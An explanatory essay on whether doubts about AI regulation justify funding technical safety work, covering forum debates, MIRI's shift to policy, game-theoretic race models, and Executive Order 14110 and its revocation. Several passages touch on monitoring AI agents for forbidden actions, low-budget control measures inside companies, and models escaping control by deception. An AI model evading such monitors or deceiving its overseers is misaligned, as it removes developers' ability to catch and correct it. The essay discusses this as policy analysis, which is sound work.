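# Doubts that AI policy can work in time, and the case for technical safety work instead

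## The argument for technical work from doubts about AI policy

AI governance consists of the laws, regulations, executive actions, international agreements and formal company commitments that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. One example is the European Union's AI Act, which sets strict requirements for high-risk uses of AI. Technical safety work is research and engineering that aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend, and to detect when they don't. For example, an engineer might build a monitor that watches a company's own AI agents and raises an alarm if one of them tries something forbidden. Much of the field is called alignment, the attempt to give AI systems the aims their developers want.

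Many people in AI policy and technical safety share a fear that a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) will build a system it cannot control, with catastrophic results. The two fields also seek funding from many of the same donors, so it matters which kind of work deserves the next dollar or the next career. One common argument for technical work starts from pessimism about politics. People who make it usually agree that good rules would help, but they expect the rules to come too late, be too weak, or be undone when the government changes. They conclude that additional money and people would probably do more good in technical work.

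### The argument in steps

1. AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe if it escaped human control may arrive within years.
2. Regulatory capture, political gridlock, competition with China, preemption and rapid technical change will keep rules from binding frontier developers before then.
3. Technical results need no legislature's consent, they accumulate, and they give researchers quick feedback.
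4. Therefore extra money and talent should go to technical safety work.

Regulatory capture, one of the obstacles in the second step, occurs when an industry shapes its own regulation for its benefit, and it depends partly on money. In the comments on Ngo's *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy work*, a write-up of a debate on the web forum LessWrong, one reader used older figures to estimate that one per cent of American lobbying would cost about $35 million a year and employ about 120 lobbyists. Safety advocates might raise that much, but their opponents raise billions of dollars in capital.

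Even opponents of drastic AI regulation concede that gridlock is an obstacle. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote that decades of accumulating veto points and procedure have hobbled the American state. They observed that the federal government had taken no concrete action even on measures that people on both sides of the AI debate support, such as transparency requirements and audits.

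Competition with China gives legislators a reason to hold back, since a rule that slows American companies might let Chinese ones take the lead. States can pass their own laws, but federal law can override them, which is called preemption. Technology also changes so quickly that by the time a legislature finishes a rule for one generation, the next is already on sale. Scholars of regulation call this the pacing problem. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has argued that frightening accidents, or "warning shots", probably wouldn't change the situation much.

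The third step is intuitive but hard to document. Researchers can publish a method without winning a vote, and other teams can build on it the following month. Researchers can also usually tell when an experiment has failed, while an advocate may wait years to learn whether a bill mattered. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy and now works at the AI company Anthropic, recalls years when safety work was frustrating and gave little feedback, but he now sees many concrete projects with clear deliverables (80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on unexploited opportunities to make AI safer*, 2025). He includes non-technical projects among these, so his account is not evidence that technical work has an advantage.

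In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, expects AI systems to eventually do much of the alignment research. Slowing AI development depends on the interests and decisions of people and institutions, and he thinks this process is plausibly harder to speed up with automated labour. If he is right, technical work will get faster as AI improves, but politics mostly won't.

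The claim that technical work needs no legislature is a little too strong. Researchers need money and access to models, and governments can supply or compel both. *FLI report policymaking in the pause*, a summary of a brief from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, lists more public funding for technical safety research among its measures, alongside audits and liability. Mayank Kejriwal, in USC Viterbi's *Why Talk About AI Governance if AI Isn't Governable?* (2025), likewise wants a national policy of partnerships between universities and industry to build up research on safety and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). A legislature too gridlocked to restrain AI companies may still be able to fund this research, but doing so is also AI policy.

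### Why low odds for policy are not enough

Even if everything in the second step is true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because it compares two kinds of work and the second step describes only one of them. If surgery is unlikely to help a patient, that isn't evidence that pills will. The conclusion requires a claim about the tractability of both policy and technical safety work, meaning how much progress an extra unit of effort would produce in each.

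A small model shows what the comparison turns on. Let *m* be the chance that a working safety method exists in time, and *a* the chance that all the developers whose models matter use it. The chance of safety by this route is *m* × *a*. Developers may adopt the method of their own accord, with chance *v*, and where they don't, a binding rule may force them to, with chance *r*. So:

*a* = *v* + (1 − *v*) × *r*

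A thorough sceptic about policy sets *r* at roughly zero, which makes *a* roughly equal to *v*. Each percentage point that research adds to *m* then adds about *v* points of safety, which is 0.9 points if *v* is 0.9 but only 0.1 if *v* is 0.1. The case for technical work therefore depends more on companies' goodwill the more the sceptic is right about politics.

In the same model, when *r* is near zero, each point that advocacy adds to *r* adds *m* × (1 − *v*) points of safety. A point added to *m* by research therefore does more for safety only if *v* is greater than *m* × (1 − *v*). If a working method has an even chance of existing in time, the probability of voluntary adoption must be greater than one in three. Nobody has measured these quantities, and a point of *r* may be much harder to gain than a point of *m*, as a sceptic about lobbying would say. The model also leaves out the most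 ambitious use of regulation, which is to slow AI development and give researchers time to raise *m*. Still, it separates two disputes that are easy to confuse, about whether companies will use a good method without being forced to and whether there will be a good method at all.

Extra effort is also limited by people's skills. Donors can move money freely between the two fields, but most people can't switch so easily. Someone with a gift for machine learning research may be a poor lobbyist, and a good lobbyist is even more likely to be a poor machine learning researcher. A donor can take the conclusion as it stands, but someone choosing a career has to weigh it against what she is good at.

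### Will companies adopt a cheap method unforced?

The most hopeful form of the argument appears in forum discussions among people who worry about AI catastrophe. One commenter argued that most AI companies at least profess to care about safety, and that several spend significant sums on alignment research. Companies also have a commercial motive, on this view, because safe AI is easier to sell than unsafe AI and shareholders gain nothing from a catastrophe that kills them. So if researchers can solve alignment without too high an alignment tax (the money, speed, capability or users a developer loses by adopting a safety method), the leading companies will use the solution. To the commenter, this seemed more likely than beating those same companies in a lobbying contest. The commenter did not think the case conclusive and favoured funding both technical and policy work, with attention to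 diminishing returns in each.

The argument is weakest in assuming that safety measures will not cost too much. A company that benefits from safety in the long run can still lose a quarter's lead over its competitors by spending on it now. A developer may also wrongly believe that its system is already safe, in which case the prospect of its shareholders dying gives it no reason to spend anything on safety.

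In his interview with Wiblin, Karnofsky answers that well-chosen measures can bring very large safety benefits while burdening a company so little that other companies will copy them. Yet he doesn't treat such measures as a substitute for rules. 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025) lists among his hopes for a frontier company that it will develop low-burden measures that competitors might adopt and prototype policies that regulators could mandate.

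Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, starts from a bleaker picture of the companies. In *Ten people on the inside* (January 2025), he asks readers to imagine a developer that is in a hurry, occasionally talks about AI risk and doesn't take misalignment seriously. Ten of its employees do take it seriously, but they have little political capital, so the company will remove any safety measure they install that isn't cheap or that gets in anyone else's way. He considers it fairly likely that, if powerful AI comes soon, at least some leading companies will be no more willing to act on safety than this one. He thinks too much safety planning assumes a responsible developer with a comfortable lead, and he wants more researchers to prepare low-budget methods now, in a form that outsiders can hand to those ten people.

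In his post, Shlegeris drops the assumption of goodwill and still finds something for technical researchers to do. In the terms of the model, he expects *v* to be low for expensive methods and tries to find methods for which it is higher. He doesn't argue against governance, and he says little about legislation.

Readers of the post doubted that even this would work. One, drawing on experience at Google, replied that almost no useful measure leaves everyone's workflow untouched, although he later allowed that after-the-fact monitoring of a company's internal AI use might come close. He also thought that the ten would get well under one per cent of the company's computing power, rather than the three per cent Shlegeris had imagined, but that they could do useful work with it. Another reader pointed out that a company might wall its teams off from one another or stop hiring people who worry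 about misalignment. These objections describe an adoption problem, in which the developers whose models matter may not adopt a safety method that works in research. Sceptics about policy have at least as much reason to fear this problem as anyone else.

### Is there anything to mandate?

A different forum argument is that regulation is useless until researchers have an alignment method for it to require. A legislature can order companies to use a known method but not to discover one, and a compulsory safety review only gives the appearance of safety if nobody can tell a safe system from a dangerous one.

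One commenter, who put only 60 to 75 per cent credence in his own reasoning, saw an ordinary role for government under three conditions: AI progress is gradual and spread over many developers, experts agree on a safety method that works, and the method costs enough that companies are tempted to skip it. A government could then tax or ban unsafe AI as it does pollution. Without an agreed method, it couldn't tell which AI to restrict, and companies would adopt the method anyway if it cost nothing extra. The only other case he could imagine was a worldwide coalition that outlaws advanced AI outside its own project, which he found implausible.

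Others add that premature regulation could do harm. A regulator might require an alignment procedure that doesn't work and pull researchers away from better ones, or impose licences that small research groups can't afford. Regulation might also push AI work into countries with less concern for safety.

The best reply to this argument is that recognising danger may be easier than building something safe. An inspector can close a cracked bridge without knowing how to design one that will last a century. A government could forbid a whole class of systems while their safety remains unknown, and it could rely on outside experts to decide which research to fund, as governments do in other sciences. The lack of known safety methods is therefore a strong argument against laws that prescribe a technique, but a much weaker one against laws that require evidence or impose delay.

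People who doubt AI policy may also doubt that technical work will succeed. One commenter argued that plausible regulation is useless without a safety method to mandate. He added that no such method exists, that researchers probably won't find one in time, and that he expected catastrophe by default.

### The opposite conclusion from similar doubts

Others start from the same short timelines and conclude that governance should take priority. If too little time remains and companies won't implement what alignment researchers produce, they argue, both are coordination problems that more research papers won't solve. *Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment* (2024), a post addressed to effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good), argues that an independent researcher may find a safeguard, but the company that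 ought to use it may decline because it takes time and effort. The post also claims that much alignment research makes AI more capable and so brings the danger closer.

MIRI, which became known for technical alignment research, changed course on similar grounds. According to *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, the institute announced at the end of 2024 that it would turn to informing policymakers and the public. It said it considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments act together to suspend frontier AI research. In *Where I am donating in 2024*, a donor likewise finds policy more promising because they see a disturbingly high chance that alignment research won't be finished before superintelligent AI arrives.

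This inference has the same gap as the one it opposes, because alignment could be too slow and a treaty slower still. Its defenders offer some evidence that politicians are easier to reach than sceptics suppose. The campaign group ControlAI wrote to British members of parliament and peers without prior contacts, obtained 60 meetings, and persuaded 20 of the people it met to sign a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. That is a strikingly high rate for cold letters. However, politicians risk very little by signing a statement, and their signatures place no burden on AI companies.

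Another argument for regulation doesn't depend on alignment being hard. If one company builds a safe system, that doesn't by itself stop a careless competitor from building an unsafe one, so somebody must still restrain the competitor. The usual reply is that a powerful aligned system could help detect and block unsafe ones. It might, but if a government directs that effort, it is using the safe system to regulate.

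Ngo favoured policy work because governments are very big levers, given their scale and their power to coerce. His opponent in the debate, Ben Pace, argued that a few extreme successes account for most of the good that small groups do, and that AI policy is a poor place to look for them.

Carlsmith argues that people should hold the premise about competition with China less firmly. The race need not be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though people often treat it as one. Suppose that the risk of extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if the rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. If the rival is going to rush, you have reason to rush too. But if the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10 to 50 per cent, and victory may not be worth that. Mutual restraint can then be stable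 once both sides expect it. Carlsmith admits that the example fails if one government doesn't believe in the danger, and he considers serious international restraint unlikely. But he thinks people dismiss it too quickly, because political will may change as AI begins to transform the world. He supports a large effort on restraint, but rejects the advice to give up technical work for it.

### Doubting that drastic policy is needed

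Narayanan and Kapoor don't support the argument for technical work, though they are easy to mistake for supporters. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they maintain that people can keep control of AI without drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to change how they work. They therefore reject the first step of the argument. They also reject its conclusion, because they don't believe that safety depends on a technical discovery.

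They also write that governments can and must regulate AI in highly consequential uses, as they curbed automated trading after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. Their main recommendation is resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb harm and recover from it. For instance, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track access to dangerous materials to guard against AI-assisted biological attacks. They oppose "nonproliferation", the attempt to confine powerful AI to a few hands through licences or bans on openly released models. They consider it unenforceable, and dangerous because everything then depends on a single barrier.

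Others have drawn different policies from the same premise that AI is a normal technology. In *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Ali concludes that governments should treat dominant AI suppliers as they once treated railroads, by requiring them not to discriminate and, if necessary, forcing them to separate their businesses.

Doubting that drastic policy is needed is different from doubting that policy can work, but one person can hold both doubts. Kapoor and Narayanan do so in their 2026 essay, which combines opposition to emergency powers with a gloomy account of ordinary American lawmaking. They propose repairing the lawmaking. They also explain that emergency powers tempt people who have given up on Congress because the president can act alone. This complicates the claim about gridlock, since a president can issue an executive order quickly even when Congress is stuck, though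 the next president can cancel it.

### Three tests for a rule

The second step of the argument is a prediction about laws and orders, so the record of actual attempts to govern AI can be evidence for or against it. Three tests make the prediction specific.

The first is lead time, which runs from the formal proposal of a rule to when it can be enforced. Counting only to the date a president or governor signs a law often understates it, because duties may begin years later and penalties later still. If powerful AI is forecast to arrive in three years, a rule with a four-year lead time would come too late, even if it is well written.

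The next question is whether the rule is binding, meaning that a company must follow it even when it would prefer not to, because someone can detect and penalize a breach. A prohibition that no inspector can check isn't binding, and neither is a promise that a company may withdraw when keeping it becomes expensive. A binding rule can also require only something minor. For example, a law that fines developers for failing to publish a safety plan may still leave them free to write a weak one.

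Finally, a rule answers the sceptic only if it is in force when the systems it was written for arrive. Before then, courts can strike it down, a new administration can revoke it, Congress can preempt it, and the legislature that passed it can postpone its duties under pressure from industry.

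## Early reluctance about politics among AI safety researchers

Many people who feared advanced AI had dismissed politics long before any government tried to regulate it. This is well documented for MIRI and LessWrong, a forum that grew up around the same circle. MIRI wrote in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that it had mostly spent its time on alignment research and on outreach to potential alignment researchers. Its members gave some of their reasons at the time, but these don't always match the reasons people gave in hindsight.

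### The 2007 essay

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote *Politics is the Mind-Killer* in 2007, before LessWrong existed, and it became the forum's best-known warning about politics. He argued that people still treat political disputes as matters of life and death, which they once were. They defend every argument on their own side and attack every argument on the other, even if they weigh evidence fairly at work. He advised anyone teaching a lesson about reasoning to avoid examples from current politics, and to use Louis XVI if the lesson needed a political example. He added that he wasn't asking readers to be apolitical.

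The essay doesn't discuss regulating AI, though readers could draw from it a reason to keep AI away from political parties, since once one party takes up a cause, the other may feel obliged to oppose it. LessWrong users turned the essay's advice into something closer to a taboo. One user reread the essay and asked where anyone had established the taboo. Another thought it weird to discuss ethics and machines that take over the world while expecting never to meet a political controversy, since such a machine would presumably take money and status from every working politician. The essay helps explain why people on the forum had little practice talking about politics, but it doesn't show that they had studied AI policy and found it hopeless.

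### The hope of solving the problem directly

MIRI's founders at first wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring better morals. Yudkowsky abandoned that assumption, and around 2003 the institute turned to what he called Friendly AI, an early name for alignment. A commenter on *What Just Happened?*, a retrospective on the field, recalled that MIRI had planned to build a self-improving Friendly AI with a small team and perhaps a single philosopher. People who believed in such a plan would have seen little need for legislation. But someone who discussed MIRI's 2013 strategy at the time described it as mostly making progress in mathematics and getting academic mathematicians interested.

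MIRI also explained its reasoning in hindsight. It wrote in 2024 that the difficulty of enacting and enforcing an international agreement had seemed obvious, so it had placed much more hope in alignment, even though alignment had made little progress. In its simplest form, the argument for technical work is this comparison between two poor options, though MIRI had spent years testing alignment and very little time testing whether an agreement was possible.

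In December 2020, Soares wrote that the research push MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed". The institute then spent two years looking for other plans before it turned to policy. Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong contributor, argues in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) that the arguments available at the time were enough to show that MIRI's original plan was bad, without waiting to learn how hard alignment was. A commenter who was less critical of MIRI expected whoever eventually builds superintelligence to face the same problems, including that a few people could seize enormous power, and to do no better than MIRI would have done in 2010.

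### Practical objections to slowing AI down

By 2022, LessWrong users were giving more practical reasons for doubt. In one thread, a user gave policy a better than 50 per cent chance of success if people tried it seriously. Another told him to start with a ban on gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous so that scientists can study them. Such a ban ought to be easier to achieve than AI policy, yet the American government had suspended funding for the research only to lift the suspension three years later. According to one participant, a prominent researcher kept his funding throughout because officials decided that the suspension didn't cover his work.

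A sceptic in the same thread questioned a ban on dangerous AI for practical reasons, not because of a taboo on politics. He asked what the ban would say. If an office had to approve programs before anyone ran them, it would need staff who could recognise a dangerous one. If lawyers looked for violations instead, they would mostly catch companies that broke the rules in public. He guessed that a limit on computing power would have a better chance than a rule that had to define dangerous AI, if advanced AI turned out to need a lot of computing power.

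In December 2022, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts published *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, in which she answered the reasons people had given her for not trying to slow AI down. Some said regulators understood too little about advanced AI to regulate it well. The blogger Scott Alexander had raised the worry that pressure from safety advocates would mainly slow the most careful developers and leave the race to reckless ones. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expected regulation to fail because politicians, voters and businesses all like the jobs and cures that research produces. He also thought pushing for regulation would make AI researchers see safety advocates as enemies and Luddites.

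Grace found a double standard in this. People who believed they might design a safe superintelligence, an absurdly difficult task, dismissed slowing AI because it would be hard. She also pointed out that societies often hold back valuable technology for safety or ethical reasons. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Many countries barely pursue human cloning, though no treaty obliges them to abstain. These cases show that restraint is possible, but several of her examples concern products that a regulator must approve before sale, and AI had no such regulator.

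Her reply to the worry about a race is more precise. Suppose that two players can each build a powerful AI at a cost of one unit. If only one builds, the builder takes ten units from the other. But if anyone builds, there is a 50 per cent chance that everything is destroyed and both lose ten. Your expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
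| You hold back | −10 | 0 |

In Grace's model, the best choice depends on the chance of destruction, *p*. If your rival holds back, building has a payoff of 9 − 20*p*, which is worse than holding back once *p* exceeds 45 per cent. If your rival builds, joining in has a payoff of −1 − 10*p*, which is worse than the −10 from holding back once *p* exceeds 90 per cent. So racing is always better below 45 per cent, holding back is always better above 90 per cent, and in between it is better to do whatever your rival does. Grace says she made the payoffs up, and different payoffs would change the thresholds. The model still undermines the claim that competition always makes racing rational, and Carlsmith's example of mutual restraint has the same structure.

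In another of her models, each player divides effort between safety and speed, and half of one player's safety work also protects the other. Even if the opponent puts all its effort into speed and an unsafe system has only a modest chance of causing doom, a player's best choice can be to work only on safety and lose the race. This result supports technical work, but it depends on the rival using the research. In a conversation Grace reports, a friend objected that you can't know whether the other side will.

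### MIRI's change of strategy

Public discussion of AI changed quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. An open letter in March 2023 called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined hundreds of scientists and public figures in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Later that year, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a forum on AI by asking participants for their probability of doom. Malo Bourgon, by then MIRI's chief executive, attended and wrote that his colleagues wouldn't have predicted this much interest at the start of the year.

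In January 2024, MIRI announced that during 2023 it had started to prioritize policy and communication over research. It said it made the change because it had less hope that anyone would solve alignment in time and was encouraged by the public response to its warnings. Bourgon wrote that "policy efforts like this seem very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan looked worse.

A sceptic about policy could accept almost everything MIRI believed about governments and still disagree with its conclusion, because they differ most over alignment. One defender of the new strategy commented that he would be much less keen on government intervention without the premise that researchers won't solve alignment in time. MIRI also wanted to halt development, rather than require companies to adopt a known safety method.

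Not everyone at MIRI agreed. In a published note of dissent, a staff member named Lisa argued that research was the institute's greater strength. She thought influencing decision makers at AI companies and building a scientific consensus on the risks were more promising than hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. But she wanted more of the research to support regulation, for instance by working out how to measure whether a system is safe. One reader objected to the despair about alignment itself. She estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to the problem, and that they shared many of the same assumptions. Physicists had spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein showed it was unnecessary, and she thought someone with better concepts might solve alignment just as suddenly.

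MIRI's new policy aims were drastic. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* described agreements between governments to stop frontier development "for a very long time", and the *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* set the goal of persuading major powers to shut it down worldwide. Later that year, a member of the communications team told the forum user Roko that MIRI now had a technical governance team, did much less alignment research than before, and did some work in Washington within the legal limits on American charities. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares called for an international halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for a general audience.

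### Had the sceptics underestimated governments?

In early November 2023, the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett argued that people who shared his worries about AI were wrong to assume, as many of their stories about the future did, that humanity would ignore the danger until it was too late. Within a few months there had been the two open letters, hearings in Congress, an international summit in Britain and an executive order from President Biden, even though AI had hardly affected the economy. Barnett expected rules to tighten as AI became more powerful. He gave a 60 to 90 per cent chance that by 2035 the United States would have sensible requirements to test the most powerful models for deception.

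Barnett thought that if regulation was coming anyway, safety advocates should worry about its quality and put less effort into broad public advocacy. As a warning, he cited the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which made it illegal to bypass copy protection even for lawful purposes and may have discouraged research on cryptography.

Several readers agreed that they had underestimated how soon governments would act, but one thought Barnett's conclusion was premature. This reader said that the declaration from the British summit was vague and barely mentioned losing control of AI, and that a government might pass a mostly sensible law but leave a huge gap for openly released models. The reader also gave advocates much of the credit for the recent activity, so it might fade if they stopped. Barnett replied that his claim was about the direction of policy and that he didn't think existing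 measures were sufficient.

The evidence from 2023 supports Barnett on political attention. MIRI admitted that politicians listened sooner than people there had expected. The argument for technical work, however, rests on a prediction about binding rules. A summit declaration binds nobody, and an executive order may not outlast the president who signed it. In 2025, two LessWrong users cited the signatures that ControlAI had collected from British politicians as proof that sceptics about governance were badly calibrated, but those signatures don't bind anyone either.

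### Had advocacy backfired?

Ben Landau-Taylor, a writer who had spent time in the same community, was much harsher in "The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers" (*Palladium*, 2025). He argued that the advocates agreed on little except slowing AI to buy time, and had no shared idea of what to do with that time. If they convinced the American government that AI mattered, he expected it to develop AI for the military, as it had done with other powerful technologies over the past century. He also blamed the movement for helping to create the companies it feared. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, had donated to MIRI under its earlier name and met a founder of DeepMind at one of its events. In 2017, the safety-minded funder Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI.

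LessWrong readers disputed much of this. One said that most people who want to buy time want it for alignment research, which accumulates in a way that political institutions don't. Another said that policy organisations mostly work on aims such as transparency and funding for safety research, which don't require a pause. One reader, however, recalled the prediction about the military as the reason safety advocates had mostly stayed away from government until two or three years earlier. If that later recollection is accurate, some of them avoided politics because they thought governments might respond too eagerly.

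Landau-Taylor's strongest evidence of harm mostly concerns attempts to influence AI through the people who build it, such as introducing an investor to DeepMind or giving money to OpenAI, rather than through legislation. Advocates of technical work also hope to influence AI through its developers. If those efforts sped up the race, they are evidence against relying on friendly developers at least as much as against lobbying. Landau-Taylor also does not support the argument for technical work, because he sees no good reason to expect superintelligence soon.

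### How much governance does LessWrong discuss?

The two users who cited ControlAI also asked why LessWrong paid so little attention to governance. A respondent doubted the premise and classified a sample of posts with the "AI" tag. He found that 34 per cent were clearly relevant to governance and another 12 per cent might be. One of the questioners judged the same list by title and got 12 to 15 per cent, or 9 to 13 per cent without their own post.

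The respondent counted any post with a bearing on policy, while the questioner counted only posts about policy itself. The percentages imply a sample of only about 33 posts, so a few borderline cases could change the result substantially. The respondent guessed that the figure for all posts on the site was 10 to 20 per cent.

Even an exact count of posts would be a poor measure of effort, because a low share of posts about policy is compatible with a great deal of work in Washington or Brussels. One explanation offered in the discussion was that many of the most capable people had already moved into policy and had no reason to post about it on LessWrong. Others noted that policy writers tend to publish in their own newsletters, and that people who work with politicians may not want their names on a forum with unusual views.

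### Why the origin of the view doesn't settle it

People who distrust politics out of habit may still be right that Congress won't act, so this history doesn't refute the argument for technical work. Nor does despair about alignment, which leads some people to policy, show that a treaty is possible. The history does affect how much an outsider should infer from the number of people who accept the argument. If several hundred people read the same essays and discussed them on the same forum, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the conclusion separately. The same caution applies to those who became more hopeful about policy in 2023, since most of them were reacting to the same few events.

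## The Biden executive order on AI and its revocation

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. While it was in force, it was the federal government's main attempt to find out what frontier developers were building. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch that can rely only on powers Congress or the Constitution has already given the president.

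Most of the order directed government agencies. The AI policy database AGORA, in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, classifies the order as applying mainly to government and not to private companies. The important exception was Section 4.2, which did apply to companies.

### What developers had to report

Section 4.2 relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War that lets the president demand information from companies for the sake of national defence. According to the text in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), the Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or meant to. These are general-purpose models that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack, or escape human control by deception.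 The companies had to tell the government about:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected it from intruders
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do something dangerous, and what the company had done in response

Until the Commerce Department settled on a more precise definition, the reporting requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mostly biological sequences. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). A model with a trillion parameters crosses the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about a fifth of the threshold, so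 the order was aimed mostly at the next generation of models.

The order also required anyone with a very large computing cluster to report its location and computing power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, enough to perform 10^26 operations in just under twelve days. Officials could use these reports to check on developers, because a company that didn't disclose a large training run would still have needed the machines for it.

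The duty was legally binding, since the Act makes it a crime to wilfully refuse such a demand. But it required very little of companies, which could report an alarming test result and still release the model the next day.

### Ninety days to take effect

The executive order gave the government until 28 January 2024 to require reports from the developers of the most powerful AI systems. The next day, the White House announced that it had done so under the Defense Production Act. Legislation is much slower. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025.

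Biden could move this fast only because Congress had passed a suitable law seven decades earlier. Even within the executive branch, a more durable reporting requirement took longer. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made developers report every quarter, but it hadn't finalized it when Biden left office. A final regulation would have stayed in force until the department went through the procedure for repealing it.

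### What went and what stayed

The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal the order, so its revocation should not have surprised anyone in AI policy. Trump revoked it through section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, according to *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, CounselStack's copy of the federal code. The AI order was the fifty-ninth item in a list of 78 Biden measures that Trump cancelled together.

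The revocation did not automatically cancel everything agencies had done under the order. Three days later Trump signed another order, printed in the Federal Register (2025), which told officials to review all of those actions immediately. The main measures fared very differently:

| Measure | After 20 January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Compulsory reports on large models and computing clusters | Ended, with the regulation meant to continue them unfinished |
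| Rules for federal agencies' own use of AI | The White House budget office replaced them in April 2025, but kept each agency's chief AI officer and extra checks on high-impact uses |
| Voluntary guidance on the risks of generative AI | Remained available |
| Pilot programme giving researchers computing power | Continued |
| US AI Safety Institute | Continued under a new name |
| Testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Continued, later renegotiated |

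Only the measure in the first row imposed a legal duty on frontier developers, and that duty lasted less than a year. The other measures applied to the government itself, offered something useful, or depended on companies' consent.

A later president could reverse the revocation as easily as Biden issued the original order. Trump left the Defense Production Act in place, so as long as Congress keeps renewing it, that president could demand the same reports within another 90 days. The reporting duty would then depend on who wins each election, which gives companies little reason to build permanent safety teams around it.

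### The institute that outlived the order

The US AI Safety Institute tested advanced models for the government. The Commerce Department created it in November 2023 at Biden's direction, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). The executive order's text never mentions the institute, though people often credit the order with founding it, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) does. Revoking the order therefore didn't abolish the institute. The institute was also part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a much older agency that Trump had no plan to close.

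In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. Later that year the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the companies released them, though neither company was legally required to take part.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". The department's accompanying task list still included voluntary agreements with developers and evaluations of their models. Axios reported that people had expected the institute to turn from safety to speeding up AI, but that it kept testing.

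The programme even grew in May 2026, when CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the agreements and said that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to suit the new administration's instructions.

CAISI was renamed a second time in the autumn, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Trump had ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications, though both terms have the same legal definition for now, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The institute's own page on NIST's site, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence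 (CAISSI)*, lists much the same tasks as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". They still include testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and also guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

### A small staff with no legal powers

The institute had survived to 2026 but had little influence. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put its funding for the year at about $15 million, with $10 million from Congress and the rest from half of a two-year loan. Its British counterpart had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Transformer, a news site, gave an unflattering account of the institute, though the site's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also pays for AI safety work. It reported that the institute had strong technical staff, including Paul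 Christiano, who once led alignment research on language models at OpenAI, but that no company or agency was legally obliged to listen to them. The safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published for their newest models listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI.

The White House also interfered directly. In April it removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. It seems this was partly because he had worked at Anthropic, which the administration disliked. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. In May the Commerce Department took details of the new testing agreements off its website without explanation.

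In June officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Some of the institute's work has still appeared. NIST's page for the institute carries an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after the Journal's story, and NIST has since published the institute's advice on handling incidents during AI training and testing. The Associated Press therefore went too far when it reported, five months after the pause, that the institute had stopped publishing its research altogether. But the public has lost a steady supply of independent findings about American models.

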